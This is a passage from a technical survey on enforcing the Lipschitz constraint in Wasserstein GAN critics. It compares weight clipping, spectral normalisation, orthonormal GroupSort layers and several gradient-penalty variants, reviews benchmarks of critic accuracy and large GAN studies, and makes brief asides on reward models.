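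Those measurements do not quite establish that the discriminator was even approximately 1-Lipschitz. A convolutional layer applies a small filter at every position of an image, and Miyato and colleagues normalised the filter's weights as a matrix without accounting for the overlaps between positions. For example, a 3 by 3 filter whose nine weights are all ⅓ has norm 1 as a row of nine numbers, but on an image of constant brightness it outputs three times the input. Their standard discriminator has four layers with 3 by 3 filters, which can each stretch distances by a factor of up to 3, and three layers with 4 by 4 filters that move two pixels at a time, which can each stretch them by a factor of up to 2. Multiplying these factors gives a bound of 648 rather than 1. Miyato and colleagues acknowledge the discrepancy in a footnote and treat it as a fixed factor. The upper limit is fixed, so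 the same Lipschitz bound still applies to every critic that training could reach.

The images were good. The table gives the results for the paper's standard convolutional networks, with each method at its best settings. Higher Inception scores and lower Fréchet Inception Distances (FID) are better. STL-10 is a more varied set of photographs than CIFAR-10.

| Method | Loss | CIFAR-10 Inception score | CIFAR-10 FID | STL-10 FID |
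|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight clipping | Original GAN | 6.41 | 42.6 | 64.2 |
| Gradient penalty | Original GAN | 6.93 | 37.7 | not given |
| Gradient penalty | Wasserstein | 6.68 | 40.2 | 55.1 |
| Orthonormal regularisation | Original GAN | 7.40 | 29.0 | 46.7 |
| Spectral normalisation | Original GAN | 7.42 | 29.3 | 53.1 |

Orthonormal regularisation, which adds a loss term that pushes all the singular values towards 1, did about as well as spectral normalisation on CIFAR-10 and better on STL-10. Spectral normalisation was more robust to high learning rates than the gradient penalty and needed less computation. Miyato and colleagues report that it produced the first decent images of ImageNet's thousand classes from a single generator and discriminator.

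But Miyato and colleagues got all their spectral normalisation results with either the original GAN loss or a hinge loss, not the Wasserstein loss. The hinge loss stops rewarding the discriminator once it scores a real image above 1 or a generated one below −1. Their results show that limiting the weights helps adversarial training, but not whether the method can find a good Wasserstein critic.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues tested that in *Towards Efficient and Unbiased Implementation of Lipschitz Continuity in GANs* (2019) and got poor results. They placed two real and two generated points on a plane and trained a critic to separate them. With spectral normalisation, the critic settled on a suboptimal function, even with a larger network, more rounds of power iteration or much longer training. On CIFAR-10, with a residual network and the Wasserstein loss, training diverged. Training worked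 with the hinge loss and the original GAN loss, but the images were worse than those produced with the penalty Zhou and colleagues propose. They did not know the cause, but suggested that the global limit might leave much of the critic's capacity unused.

### What a norm-limited ReLU network cannot represent

A theorem in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) probably explains part of this failure. Suppose every weight matrix in a network has spectral norm at most 1, and the activation is ReLU or any other nondecreasing 1-Lipschitz function applied to each unit separately. If the network's gradient has norm 1 almost everywhere, then the network is linear.

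This is because no matrix can lengthen the gradient as it passes backwards from the output, and ReLU either leaves a component alone, if the unit is on, or sets it to zero. The gradient can reach the input with norm 1 only if no step shortens it. So every unit that affects the output must be on, and if that is true for almost every input, the ReLUs have no effect and the network is linear.

The absolute value is the simplest function this rules out. Its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0. A ReLU network normally computes it as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), using two weight matrices, a column (1, −1) and a row (1, 1), that each have norm √2. Dividing each matrix by its norm makes the network 1-Lipschitz but halves its output to |x|/2.

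The best Wasserstein critics are functions of this kind, with slope 1 along the lines of transport. In the earlier example with real piles at 3 and 8, the best critic was −|x − 3|, with a gap of 2. The halved version has a gap of 1. A linear critic with the full slope of 1 has a gap of 0, because both distributions have a mean of 5.

When Anil and colleagues trained norm-limited critics on a problem whose solution is three cones, the ReLU critic distorted the cones as training pushed its slope up. A fixed shortfall in slope would not matter, but raising the permitted constant does not correct the distorted shape.

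### Sorting instead of cutting off

Anil and colleagues replace ReLU with GroupSort, an activation that divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values within each group. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin and turns each pair into its larger and smaller value. Sorting only rearranges the values, so the gradient keeps its norm during backpropagation through the activation.

A network with MaxMin can represent the absolute value exactly while keeping the norm of each weight matrix at 1. The first layer turns x into x/√2 and −x/√2, and MaxMin sorts these into |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2. The last layer subtracts the second from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x|.

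The matrices also have to preserve the gradient, which spectral normalisation does not ensure because it fixes only the largest singular value. Anil and colleagues set all the singular values to 1, which makes the matrix orthonormal, and prove that a network with gradient norm 1 can still compute the same function under this restriction. They use an iterative method published by Björck and Bowie in 1971, which in its simplest form replaces each singular value s with 1.5s − 0.5s³. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. Two or three iterations per step were enough during training, and 15 or more at the end tightened the Lipschitz guarantee.

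To compare these choices, Anil and colleagues trained two GANs, one on handwritten digits and one on CIFAR-10, and froze the generators. They then trained new three-layer critics to estimate the Wasserstein distance between generated and real images.

| Activation | Weight constraint | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Spectral normalisation | 0.95 | 1.12 |
| ReLU | Orthonormal | 1.40 | 1.39 |
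| MaxMin | Spectral normalisation | 1.36 | 1.62 |
| MaxMin | Orthonormal | 2.16 | 2.08 |
| GroupSort, groups of 9 | Orthonormal | 2.31 | 2.23 |

These critics are all 1-Lipschitz, so apart from sampling error they cannot overestimate the distance, and the highest estimate is the most accurate. The ReLU critic with spectral normalisation therefore measured at most 41% of the distance on digits and about half on CIFAR-10. Its activation and weight constraint both contributed to the underestimate.

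Critics that use sorting can still underestimate the distance or be hard to train. On cones in 512 dimensions, where the true distance is 1, a seven-layer MaxMin critic reached 0.88 and a ReLU critic of the same depth reached 0.49. A critic that sorted all the units of a layer together reached 1.00, but Anil and colleagues found that such networks were often harder to train.

They also prove that GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set. The proof limits the largest row sum of absolute values in most of the matrices, instead of the spectral norm. Whether the result holds under the spectral norm was still an open question when they wrote. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves universal approximation for a family of 1-Lipschitz residual networks, whose layers add a correction to their input.

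### Later 1-Lipschitz layers

Much of the later work extends orthonormal weights to convolutions. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019) introduced convolutions that preserve the gradient's norm. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists several successors, some of which let a layer shrink distances but not stretch them. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) notes that the product bound becomes tight with orthogonal layers and MaxMin. The gap between 19,248 and 17 therefore does not arise. Orthogonal layers have also become faster. *Orthogonium* (2026), a software library of such layers, reports a slowdown of about 10% against ordinary convolutions on ImageNet.

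Nearly all of this work is about image classifiers, where a known Lipschitz constant gives a guarantee against tampering. If a 1-Lipschitz classifier scores the winning class 1.42 points above the runner-up, changing the image by a Euclidean distance of 1 or less cannot change the answer. Brau and colleagues stress that the guaranteed answer may still be wrong. Likewise, a small constant would make a reward model's scores stable but not necessarily correct.

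There is less evidence for GAN critics. Anil and colleagues trained Wasserstein GANs with their layers and showed some samples, but left a proper study to others. Reward models pose a further problem because they contain attention layers, which Brau and colleagues single out as the exception among standard layers because they lack a finite Lipschitz constant.

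## Enforcing the constraint through gradient penalties

Constraining the critic's weights enforces the Lipschitz bound at every input, but it also shrinks the set of functions the critic can represent. Gulrajani and colleagues instead proposed WGAN-GP, which measures the gradient of the critic's score at sampled points in every update and adds a penalty to the loss wherever the gradient's norm differs from 1.

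### The penalised loss

The critic f is trained to minimise

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[f(\tilde{x})] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[f(x)] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\left[\left(\|\nabla f(\hat{x})\| - 1\right)^2\right].$$

The first two terms are the usual gap between average scores with its sign reversed. The third is the gradient penalty, whose weight λ was 10 in all the experiments, from toy problems to ImageNet. Each point x̂ is chosen uniformly at random from the straight line between a real sample x and a generated sample x̃.

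Suppose all the data are at 0, all the samples are at 2, and the critic is f(x) = −kx. The loss is then −2k + 10(k − 1)². It rises from −2 at k = 1 to 6 at k = 2, so the critic can't keep lowering its loss by growing steeper. The loss is lowest at k = 1.1, slightly above the limit of 1.

Gulrajani and colleagues chose these lines because the best critic has a gradient of norm 1 along the lines of optimal transport, and because nobody can check the whole input space. They did not prove that constraining the gradient on these lines is enough, but Zhou and colleagues later argued that it is. A gradient norm of at most 1 along every such line limits the score difference for every pair of a real and a generated sample, which is all that duality requires, as with Xu's looser condition. This justifies the choice of region, though training applies the penalty only at a sample of the points in it.

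### One training step

With the default settings, a training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of real images and a batch of noise vectors, and turn the noise into images with the generator.
2. Pair each real image with a generated one, draw a random number ε between 0 and 1, and mix them into x̂ = εx + (1 − ε)x̃.
3. Score the real and generated images. At each mixed image, compute the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, and take its norm.
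4. Put these numbers into the loss, differentiate it with respect to the critic's weights, and update them with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.0001.
5. After five critic updates, update the generator once to raise the average score of its images.

Step 4 differentiates a derivative. For the small network f(x) = w₂ · max(0, w₁x), the gradient with respect to x is w₁w₂ when x and w₁ are both positive. The penalty is then (|w₁w₂| − 1)², and training requires its derivatives with respect to w₁ and w₂. In a large network, software has to backpropagate from the score to the pixels and then backpropagate through that calculation to the weights.

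The second differentiation involves the second derivatives of the activation functions, which ReLU does not have at its kink. Gradient descent is therefore not guaranteed to work, but Gulrajani and colleagues trained ReLU critics without trouble. They could not train networks with ELU, whose slope is continuous but whose second derivative is not, until they replaced it with a very similar smooth function.

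Gulrajani and colleagues also removed batch normalisation from the critic, because it makes an image's score depend on the rest of the batch. The penalty is based on how each score changes with its own input, which is then only part of the function's slope. They recommend layer normalisation instead, because it uses only the statistics of a single example.

Mixing two inputs also requires a representation in which they can be blended. Two photographs can be blended pixel by pixel, but there is no text halfway between two sentences. For a small language model, Gulrajani and colleagues represented each of 32 characters as a vector of probabilities and gave these vectors directly to the critic, without choosing characters. The output had frequent spelling errors, and they were unsure whether the approach would scale.

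### Results against clipping

Gulrajani and colleagues trained GANs on photographs of bedrooms, using a standard convolutional design and six variants, including one with no normalisation and one with 101 layers in each network. They trained each design with four methods for 200,000 iterations. Only the gradient penalty successfully trained all seven designs with a single set of hyperparameters. Each of the other methods, including weight clipping, was unstable or led to mode collapse on some designs.

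On CIFAR-10, training with a gradient penalty gave a better Inception score than weight clipping and reached it sooner, even with the same optimiser and learning rate. An ordinary convolutional GAN converged faster in wall-clock time, but its score was less stable at the end of training.

The largest experiment in "Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs" compares the gradient penalty with the original GAN loss, not with weight clipping. It trains 200 randomly chosen architectures with each method on small ImageNet images. The table shows how many exceeded a given Inception score.

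| Minimum score | Original GAN | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 111 | 198 |
| 5.0 | 42 | 189 |
| 7.0 | 6 | 109 |
| 9.0 | 0 | 0 |

The difference is large, but Gulrajani and colleagues say they designed the set of architectures to show their method working well. In a CIFAR-10 test by Miyato and colleagues, the gradient penalty beat weight clipping by only about half a point of Inception score.

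### Should a gentle slope cost anything?

The penalty of Gulrajani and colleagues is two-sided, so it penalizes the critic for gradient norms below 1 as well as above. Petzka, Fischer and Lukovnikov (2017) object in *On the Regularization of Wasserstein GANs* that the Lipschitz condition forbids only norms above 1. The theorem about unit gradients does not cover the random pairs used in training, or critics that are not differentiable everywhere.

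The gradient penalty can penalize an optimal critic when real and generated samples are paired at random. If half the generated samples are at 0 and half at 10, and half the real samples are at 1 and half at 9, the Wasserstein distance is 1. A critic that rises from 0 to 1 over the first unit, stays flat until 9 and then falls back to 0 at 10 is optimal, because its mean score is 1 higher on real samples than on generated ones. But half of the random pairs join 0 with 9 or 10 with 1, and the critic is flat along eight ninths of each of those lines. The squared deviation of the gradient norm from 1 therefore averages 4/9, which gives a penalty of about 4.4 at a weight of 10.

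Petzka and colleagues illustrate the problem with kinks by placing real data at 0 and generated samples at −1 and 1. The best critic is 1 − |x|. Any smooth approximation has to level off near 0, where the two-sided penalty applies because the slope's magnitude is below 1. The same happens if Gaussian distributions replace the points, and the kink is then where the real data is densest.

They therefore propose a one-sided penalty,

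$$\lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\left[\max\left(0, \|\nabla f(\hat{x})\| - 1\right)^2\right],$$

which charges nothing until the norm exceeds 1.

For any finite set of data points, some optimal critic incurs no two-sided penalty. In the example with four points, a critic that keeps rising until 9 and then falls also has a gap of 1, and its penalty is zero. To construct such a critic from any optimal f, define g(z) as the smallest value of f(p) + ‖z − p‖ over all data points p. This g has the same scores as f at every data point, and its gradient has norm 1 almost everywhere. The objection to the two-sided penalty is therefore about training. The penalty pushes the network toward slopes and creases between the data points that the original problem does not require, and whether this does much harm is an empirical question.

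On the Swiss Roll, a toy dataset, the two-sided penalty with a weight of 10 produced neither a good critic nor a good generator, although lowering the weight to 1 stabilised training. The one-sided penalty worked at 10 and gave almost the same results at much higher weights. On CIFAR-10, Petzka and colleagues used the same networks as Gulrajani and colleagues and recorded the highest Inception score during training.

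| Penalty weight | Two-sided | One-sided |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.78 | 8.02 |
| 5 | 7.82 | 7.86 |
| 10 | 7.84 | 7.99 |
| 100 | 7.55 | 7.82 |
| 200 | 7.47 | 7.72 |

The one-sided penalty did better at every weight, but it was only modestly less sensitive to the weight. Between weights of 10 and 200, the two-sided score fell by 0.37 and the one-sided score by 0.27. Petzka and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable losses under the two penalties differ by at most the weight λ, so the penalties should behave almost identically at 0.1, yet their scores differ by 0.24. Some of the one-sided penalty's advantage may therefore be chance, especially as the reported error margins come from ten sets of images and not from repeated training.

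Petzka and colleagues also found that at a penalty weight of 5, gradient norms below 1 contributed almost nothing to the two-sided penalty. Where the two-sided penalty works well, it seems to act much like the one-sided version.

Gulrajani and colleagues considered both versions of the penalty. They reasoned that the two-sided version should not constrain the critic too much, since the best critic has gradient norm 1 in most of the relevant places anyway, and their early experiments slightly favoured it. In a test on 174 architectures, the two-sided version did better 100 times and the one-sided version 77 times. Those counts add up to 177, so at least one of the figures is wrong. Gulrajani and colleagues also say the difference is not statistically significant, and they thought the one-sided version would probably do better in some settings.

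The choice between a one-sided and a two-sided penalty probably matters little for image generation at ordinary penalty weights, but it can matter more for other objectives. *(f,Γ)-Divergences* (2020) proposes that the penalty in a soft constraint should be zero at the exact solution of the original problem. The two-sided penalty meets this condition for the Wasserstein distance, but not for a family of objectives between the Wasserstein distance and divergences such as KL, where the best function can have a slope well below 1. The Bradley-Terry loss gives no reason for a unit slope either, so a two-sided penalty on a reward model would push the scores of equally good responses apart.

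### Penalising only the steepest point

With either penalty, the critic can buy extra slope. In the example with data at 0 and samples at 2, the best slope was 1.1. Zhou and colleagues derive the general rule for a critic whose Lipschitz constant can be adjusted directly. In the notation used here, the constant with the lowest loss is

$$k^* = 1 + \frac{W}{2\lambda},$$

where W is the Wasserstein distance. With λ = 10, a distance of 20 gives a constant of 2, and a distance of 2,000 gives 101. The constant drifts towards 1 as the generator improves, so the gap in scores is not a fixed multiple of the distance. It does still fall whenever the distance falls.

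Zhou and colleagues are more concerned that the penalty applies to every sampled gradient with a norm above 1, although a function's Lipschitz constant depends only on its largest gradient norm. If the constant is 100, a point where the gradient norm is 50 also adds to the loss. The penalty therefore favors a critic that is steeper where few points are sampled, so the critic is no longer a scaled copy of the best one. This bias would remain even if the sampled points covered the lines perfectly.

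Their correction is to penalise only the largest gradient norm in each batch. Smaller gradients are then unpenalised, so the critic with the lowest loss is the optimal 1-Lipschitz critic multiplied by a constant. A stricter version, the augmented Lagrangian method, adds a term proportional to the excess slope and adjusts its coefficient after every update until the excess disappears. Each extra unit of slope widens the gap between the critic's average scores on real and generated samples by the Wasserstein distance W, so the coefficient must equal W to cancel the gain. In their experiments, the coefficient and the estimated distance overlapped almost exactly. The measured Lipschitz constant soon reached 1 and stayed close to it, whereas under both penalties it kept changing.

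Zhou and colleagues tested the corrected penalty on critics trained to separate ten photographs from ten images of random noise. With the correction, the gradient at each noise image pointed towards a different photograph. With the ordinary penalty, the gradients pointed towards blends of several photographs and missed others. But when they trained whole GANs on CIFAR-10, the image quality was nearly the same. They think this is because critics in normal training never get near the optimum, which took a million iterations to reach even with ten photographs. The bias is therefore a problem for measuring the Wasserstein distance, but apparently has little effect on image generation.

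### Searching for the worst pair

A penalty can also apply the definition of the Lipschitz condition directly, by increasing the critic's loss when its scores for two inputs differ by more than the distance between them. Petzka and colleagues tried this on random pairs of real and generated samples. It worked on toy data, but training on CIFAR-10 was very unstable.

Terjék (2019), in *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization*, suggests that penalizing random pairs works poorly because their violations are usually far from the largest. The method searches for pairs with larger violations. It shifts a real or generated image x in a random direction and takes the gradient of the change in score with respect to the shift. Rescaled to length 1, this gradient gives a direction in which the score changes quickly. The method then moves x in that direction by a random distance between 0.1 and 10 and compares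 the two scores. If the change in score exceeds the distance moved, the penalty includes the amount by which their ratio exceeds 1. One round of this search takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient penalty.

Terjék's method averaged a Fréchet Inception Distance of 12.96 over ten runs on CIFAR-10. Terjék quotes 18.86 for the two-sided gradient penalty, but that figure comes from other researchers' code. A fairer comparison is the one-sided penalty in Terjék's own code, which reached 15.42 at best by the end of training. Terjék's method also worked with batch normalisation in the critic, where its highest Inception score was 8.71, against 6.29 for the gradient penalty. On large photographs of faces it did worse than the gradient penalty, with a distance of 14.65 against 8.69, possibly because the developers of the system used in that test had tuned it for the gradient penalty.

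The critic's gradient norms settled near 5, although the target was 1. They also settled near 5 with a one-sided penalty at a weight of 0.1, but the search found many more violations with that penalty. Two critics can therefore have similar gradient norms at typical points but differ in how often they exceed the limit.

### Which penalty people use now

Researchers who train Wasserstein critics still usually choose the gradient penalty. It appears in work on vehicle security (*CANMentor* (2026)), software for generating tabular data (*TDGT* (2026)) and aircraft design, where *Condition-Enhanced Generative Adversarial Network for Aerodynamic Configuration Design of Commercial Aircraft* (2026) keeps the penalty weight of 10. A physics paper, *Generative modelling powered by room-temperature polariton condensates* (2026), calls five critic updates per generator update standard practice. *Deciding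 When to Switch* (2026) uses the penalised loss as its Wasserstein test case and finds it very sensitive to that ratio, with severe mode collapse at one critic update for every five generator updates.

*Genome-to-Image Translation* (2026), a paper on generating pictures of bacterial colonies, gives a practical reason for using a gradient penalty. The penalty does not restrict the critic's architecture, so the critic could include a large pretrained image network. Spectral normalisation or orthonormal layers would have required altering that network's weights.

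The gradient penalty is less dominant among GANs in general than these examples may suggest. *Image Modeling* (2026) calls it the standard implementation for almost all later GAN research, but this overlooks spectral normalisation and the many GANs that do not use a Wasserstein loss. Some Wasserstein critics also use a different penalty. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) uses the R1 penalty, which pushes the gradient towards 0 only at real samples. This can stabilise training, but in principle it does not limit the gap, because a critic could be flat at the data and arbitrarily steep elsewhere.

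*Forecasting Voltage Time Series under Anomalies Using a WGAN Model* (Safarabadi, 2026) describes a penalty with a moving target, equal to 1 plus γ times the average gradient norm. If γ is ½, the average norm equals the target when both are 2. If γ is 1 or more, the average norm can never equal the target, because the target rises at least as fast as the norm. At least while the target is moving, the penalty does not hold critics to the common Lipschitz bound that duality requires.

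### A penalty is not a bound

Liu (2026), in *Recovering Counterfactual Distributions via Wasserstein GANs*, adopts the gradient penalty to "strictly enforce" the Lipschitz condition, but a few pages later correctly says that the penalty enforces it softly. *Bringing Generative Learning to Representation Learning* (2025) is more careful. It trains with the penalty but says that its theory is about critics that are actually Lipschitz.

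The penalty is an average, so a rare violation adds little to it. Suppose one sampled point in 10,000 has a gradient norm of 11 and all the others have a norm of 1. With a weight of 10, the steep points add 0.1 to the loss. More than 99% of batches of 64 would contain none of these points, and updates on those batches would not correct them.

The penalty directly constrains the critic only along the sampled lines. The critic may be smooth elsewhere, but the loss does not require it. Choosing the largest gradient in a batch or searching for a pair of inputs that breaks the limit makes violations easier to find. Finding such a pair proves that the critic is not 1-Lipschitz, but failing to find one does not prove that the constraint holds. A product of layer norms bounds the critic's Lipschitz constant over all inputs, including untested ones, though the bound may be loose.

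In a GAN, the critic keeps training, so the sampled lines shift as the generator's output changes. A frozen reward model would lack that protection. If its developers had penalised its slope between the responses in their training data, the penalty would not constrain its slope around the responses that the policy learns to write later.

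## How closely trained critics meet the constraint

Weight limits and gradient penalties enforce the Lipschitz condition only approximately, so the critic's estimate of the Wasserstein distance may be far off. This does not necessarily harm training, because the generator uses only the gradient of the critic's score, which can point in the right direction even when the estimate is badly wrong.

### Critics tested against a known answer

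For two arbitrary sets of images, nobody knows what the best critic looks like, so there is nothing to compare a trained critic with. Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev (2022), in *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?*, solved this by choosing the best critic first and building the data around it. They started from the function

$$u(x) = \min_n \left( \|x - a_n\| + b_n \right),$$

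the lowest of several cones with tips at random points aₙ. Its slope is 1 almost everywhere. They then moved every image in a set some way straight down its cone. The score u falls by exactly the distance an image moves, so the gap in u between the original and the moved images equals the cost of this transport plan. By duality, this cost is the Wasserstein distance, and the gradient of u is the one a perfect critic would pass to the generator.

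The main image test used original 64 by 64 pixel images of faces to represent the real data and the moved images to represent a generator's samples. The table gives the cosine between the trained critics' gradients and the true gradient, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

| Method | Cosine, 1 cone | Cosine, 16 cones | Distance, 1 cone | Distance, 16 cones |
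|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight clipping | 0.35 | 0.48 | far above 100 | far above 100 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.36 | 0.42 | 178.8 | 78.8 |
| Two-sided gradient penalty | 0.96 | 0.92 | 212.1 | 64.4 |
| One-sided gradient penalty | 0.95 | 0.92 | 211.6 | 66.0 |
| Exact distance between batches | 0.64 | 0.25 | 66.0 | 53.5 |
| **True value** | **1** | **1** | **58.2** | **29.8** |

The penalised critics estimated the direction almost correctly, but their distance estimates were far too high. These estimates also give a lower bound on each critic's Lipschitz constant. Apart from sampling error, a 1-Lipschitz critic's gap cannot exceed the true distance, so an estimate of 212 for a distance of 58 means that the critic's constant was at least 3.6. The same argument gives a constant of at least 3.1 for spectral normalisation. It probably exceeds 1 because the usual implementation ignores the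 overlaps between the positions of a convolutional filter.

Most of the gradient penalty's error is in the critic's scale. By a rule that Zhou and colleagues derived, a critic with a penalty weight of 10 should settle at a slope of 1 + W/20. That predicts slopes of 3.9 and 2.5 here, and estimates of 228 and 74, not far above the measured 212 and 64. Solving for the distance from the measured estimates gives 56 and 27, both within 9% of the true values. The same correction works about equally well on the benchmark's two CIFAR-10 pairs. So the penalised critic seems to be close to a scaled-up copy of the best critic, but the scale factor depends on the distance the critic is supposed to measure.

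The method with the most accurate gradients also trains a second network to predict where each image should move. Its gradients had nearly the right length as well as the right direction, but its estimated distances, 37.9 and 41.2, were wrong by more than a third.

The results depend on how complicated the best critic is. On artificial data with 128 dimensions, increasing the number of cones from 4 to 256 lowered the cosine from 0.92 to 0.56 for the gradient penalty and from 0.37 to 0.09 for spectral normalisation. Networks with orthonormal weights and sorting did about as well as the gradient penalty on this kind of data, but Korotin and colleagues left them out of the image tests for lack of a convolutional version. They report a single run per result and did not train any GANs with these critics. The critics' task was also easier than in a GAN, because they were trained for thousands of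 updates on a fixed pair of distributions.

### Distances between finite samples

Two earlier studies instead compare critics' estimates with the exact distance between finite sets of real images, calculated by linear programming. In *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?*, Mallasto, Montúfar and Gerolin (2019) split each dataset in two, trained critics on 500 pairs of batches with 64 images per batch, and tested them on 100 new pairs. On CIFAR-10, critics with weight clipping underestimated the distance between new batches by an average of 27.3, and critics with a gradient penalty by 27.1, which is about the whole distance. A method called the c-transform was off by only 1.5.

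The c-transform enforces the constraint directly on each batch. For a generated image y, it replaces −f(y) in the critic's objective with the smallest value of ‖x − y‖ − f(x) over the real images x in the batch. The critic then needs no limit on its slope.

This result is weaker evidence against the gradient penalty than it seems. Both halves come from the same dataset, so there is almost no difference between the underlying distributions for a critic to learn. Two batches are far apart only because they happen to contain different images, and a critic trained on other batches can't have learned those differences. An estimate near zero is therefore roughly right for the distributions, though wrong for the batches. The c-transform does well because its formula includes the distances between the images. With it, even a critic that scored every image 0 would give an estimate equal to the average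 distance from each image in one batch to the nearest image in the other.

Mallasto and colleagues also tested critics on the images they had trained on, using two sets of 512 CIFAR-10 images. The c-transform gave the true distance of 24.8, while the gradient penalty gave 11.1 and clipping gave 4.0. Training lasted only 500 updates, though, and in a longer run the gradient penalty and clipping had not fully converged after 15,000.

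In *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) trained a critic for much longer, using 300,000 updates with a gradient penalty on two sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The true distance between the sets was 41.2. When they divided the critic's gap by the largest gradient norm they had observed, they got about a tenth of the true distance in every setting they tried.

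This need not contradict the benchmark with cones, where the penalised critics' estimates were too large, because those estimates were not corrected for slope. Dividing by the largest gradient is the right correction in theory, since it makes the critic 1-Lipschitz at the points examined, but a few steep points can then shrink the whole estimate. The task here was also harder, because unless the two sets differed systematically, the best critic had to tell thousands of individual images apart, whereas the faces in the benchmark had all moved according to one simple rule.

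### Is the exact distance a good target?

A more accurate estimate of the distance did not give better pictures. When Mallasto and colleagues trained GANs on faces, the c-transform estimated the true distance between batches far more accurately than the gradient penalty did, but its faces were blurry and looked like averages of several people. The gradient penalty produced the best faces. Stanczuk and colleagues got the same result at a higher resolution with a better network. In their run with the gradient penalty, the faces improved even though the loss did not fall. Arjovsky and colleagues had recommended the loss as a measure of progress and said they had used it to check experiments "repeatedly and without failure", but it apparently does not work for every network and method.

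A generator that minimises the exact distance between batches can be expected to produce blurred images. Two random points from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions are typically about √(2d) apart, while each is only about √d from the centre. In 100 dimensions these distances are 14 and 10. A batch of copies of the centre is therefore closer to a batch of real data than another real batch is, unless the batches are large enough to contain close matches. Stanczuk and colleagues found that this began at about 15 dimensions. The same happened with photographs of faces. The mean distance from real batches was 47.9 for a batch of identical average faces, 39.4 for a batch of cluster centres, and higher than either for a batch of other real faces, so a perfect generator would score worse on this loss than one that always produced the average face.

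Larger batches reduce the error extremely slowly, because it shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d) for n samples of data that vary in d independent ways. Stanczuk and colleagues cite an estimate that d is about 20 for CIFAR-10 images, which means that halving the error takes about a million times as many images.

To check that the critic was not causing the problem, Stanczuk and colleagues trained a generator without one, using a nearly exact calculation of the distance between batches. The generated faces were still blurry and alike, which is good evidence for the finite-sample objection. The benchmark with cones also supports the objection. The exact distance between batches of 4,096 images gave a more accurate value than the gradient penalty did, but its gradient pointed in a much worse direction.

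Stanczuk and colleagues also blame the pixel-by-pixel distance between images, which can place a slightly altered photograph further from the original than a photograph of something else. As evidence, they smoothed the transport problem so that it needed far fewer samples, and the generator's images stayed blurry. But heavy smoothing also changes what the generator minimises, so this experiment does not isolate the pixel distance as the cause. With unlimited data, the Wasserstein distance is zero only if the generator matches the data distribution exactly, whichever image distance is used. A poor image distance therefore does not make the average face the best output, though it can affect which imperfect generators score well, and in practice every generator is imperfect.

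### The loss and the slope limit

Large comparisons between GANs test more directly whether the Wasserstein loss matters. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) trained seven kinds of GAN with the same or similar networks. For each kind, they tried 100 random settings per dataset, then reran the best one 50 times. The table gives the mean Fréchet Inception Distance for four of the seven kinds; lower is better.

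| Loss and slope limit | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original loss, no limit | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| Original loss, penalty near the real data | 7.6 | 27.7 | 69.8 | 42.3 |
| Wasserstein loss, weight clipping | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| Wasserstein loss, gradient penalty | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |

Lucic and colleagues conclude that no method consistently beat the original loss. This is clearly true of the gradient penalty, which was the best method on faces but did worse than the original loss on digits, with a score three times as high. It is less clear for weight clipping, which did at least as well as the original loss on all four datasets, although the difference on digits is well within the margin of error. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the Wasserstein loss from the effect of limiting the slope, because the plain GAN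 had neither.

In *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs*, Kurach, Lucic and colleagues (2018) first kept the original loss and changed only the method of limiting the slope, using larger pictures of faces and bedrooms. Among the best 5% of models, the gradient penalty and spectral normalisation both improved on a discriminator without a limit, but neither made training fully stable. Kurach and colleagues then combined both methods with the original, Wasserstein and least-squares losses. Spectral normalisation consistently improved the images. The gradient penalty helped in some cases, with no clear trend, and might have done better with longer training. They judged the original loss stable enough across datasets and settings.

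Smaller experiments had similar results. In Miyato and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the gradient penalty did slightly better with the original GAN loss than with the Wasserstein loss. Stanczuk and colleagues trained GANs on eight clusters of points and found, judging from plots of the samples, that a discriminator built to be 1-Lipschitz improved the results with either loss. The theory behind the original loss does not require a Lipschitz discriminator, so the benefit of limiting the slope cannot come only from a better estimate of the Wasserstein distance.

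### Training in circles

The Lipschitz condition also does not ensure that training settles down. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) demonstrates this with a GAN that has one parameter in each network. All the real data are at 0, all the generated samples are at θ, and the critic is f(x) = ψx. The critic's gap is −ψθ and the generator tries to raise its samples' score, ψθ. If both networks follow their gradients in very small steps, then

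$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \psi, \qquad \frac{d\psi}{dt} = -\theta.$$

The sum θ² + ψ² stays constant, so the two parameters move around a circle. When the samples reach the data at 0, the critic still has a slope, which pushes them past 0 before it begins to reverse. With steps of ordinary size and simultaneous updates, the parameters slowly spiral outwards.

If training starts at θ = 1 with a flat critic, the slope never exceeds 1 on this circle, so the critic is always 1-Lipschitz. The generator still never converges. A one-sided penalty would be zero throughout. A two-sided penalty would make matters worse, because it pulls the slope towards 1 or −1, while the generator can come to rest only if the slope is 0. Training the critic to its optimum before every generator update would stop the circling. But the best slope would still be 1 or −1 however close the samples were to the data, so with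 a fixed step size the samples would generally keep jumping back and forth across 0. Close to the solution, the original loss produces the same circles at half the speed.

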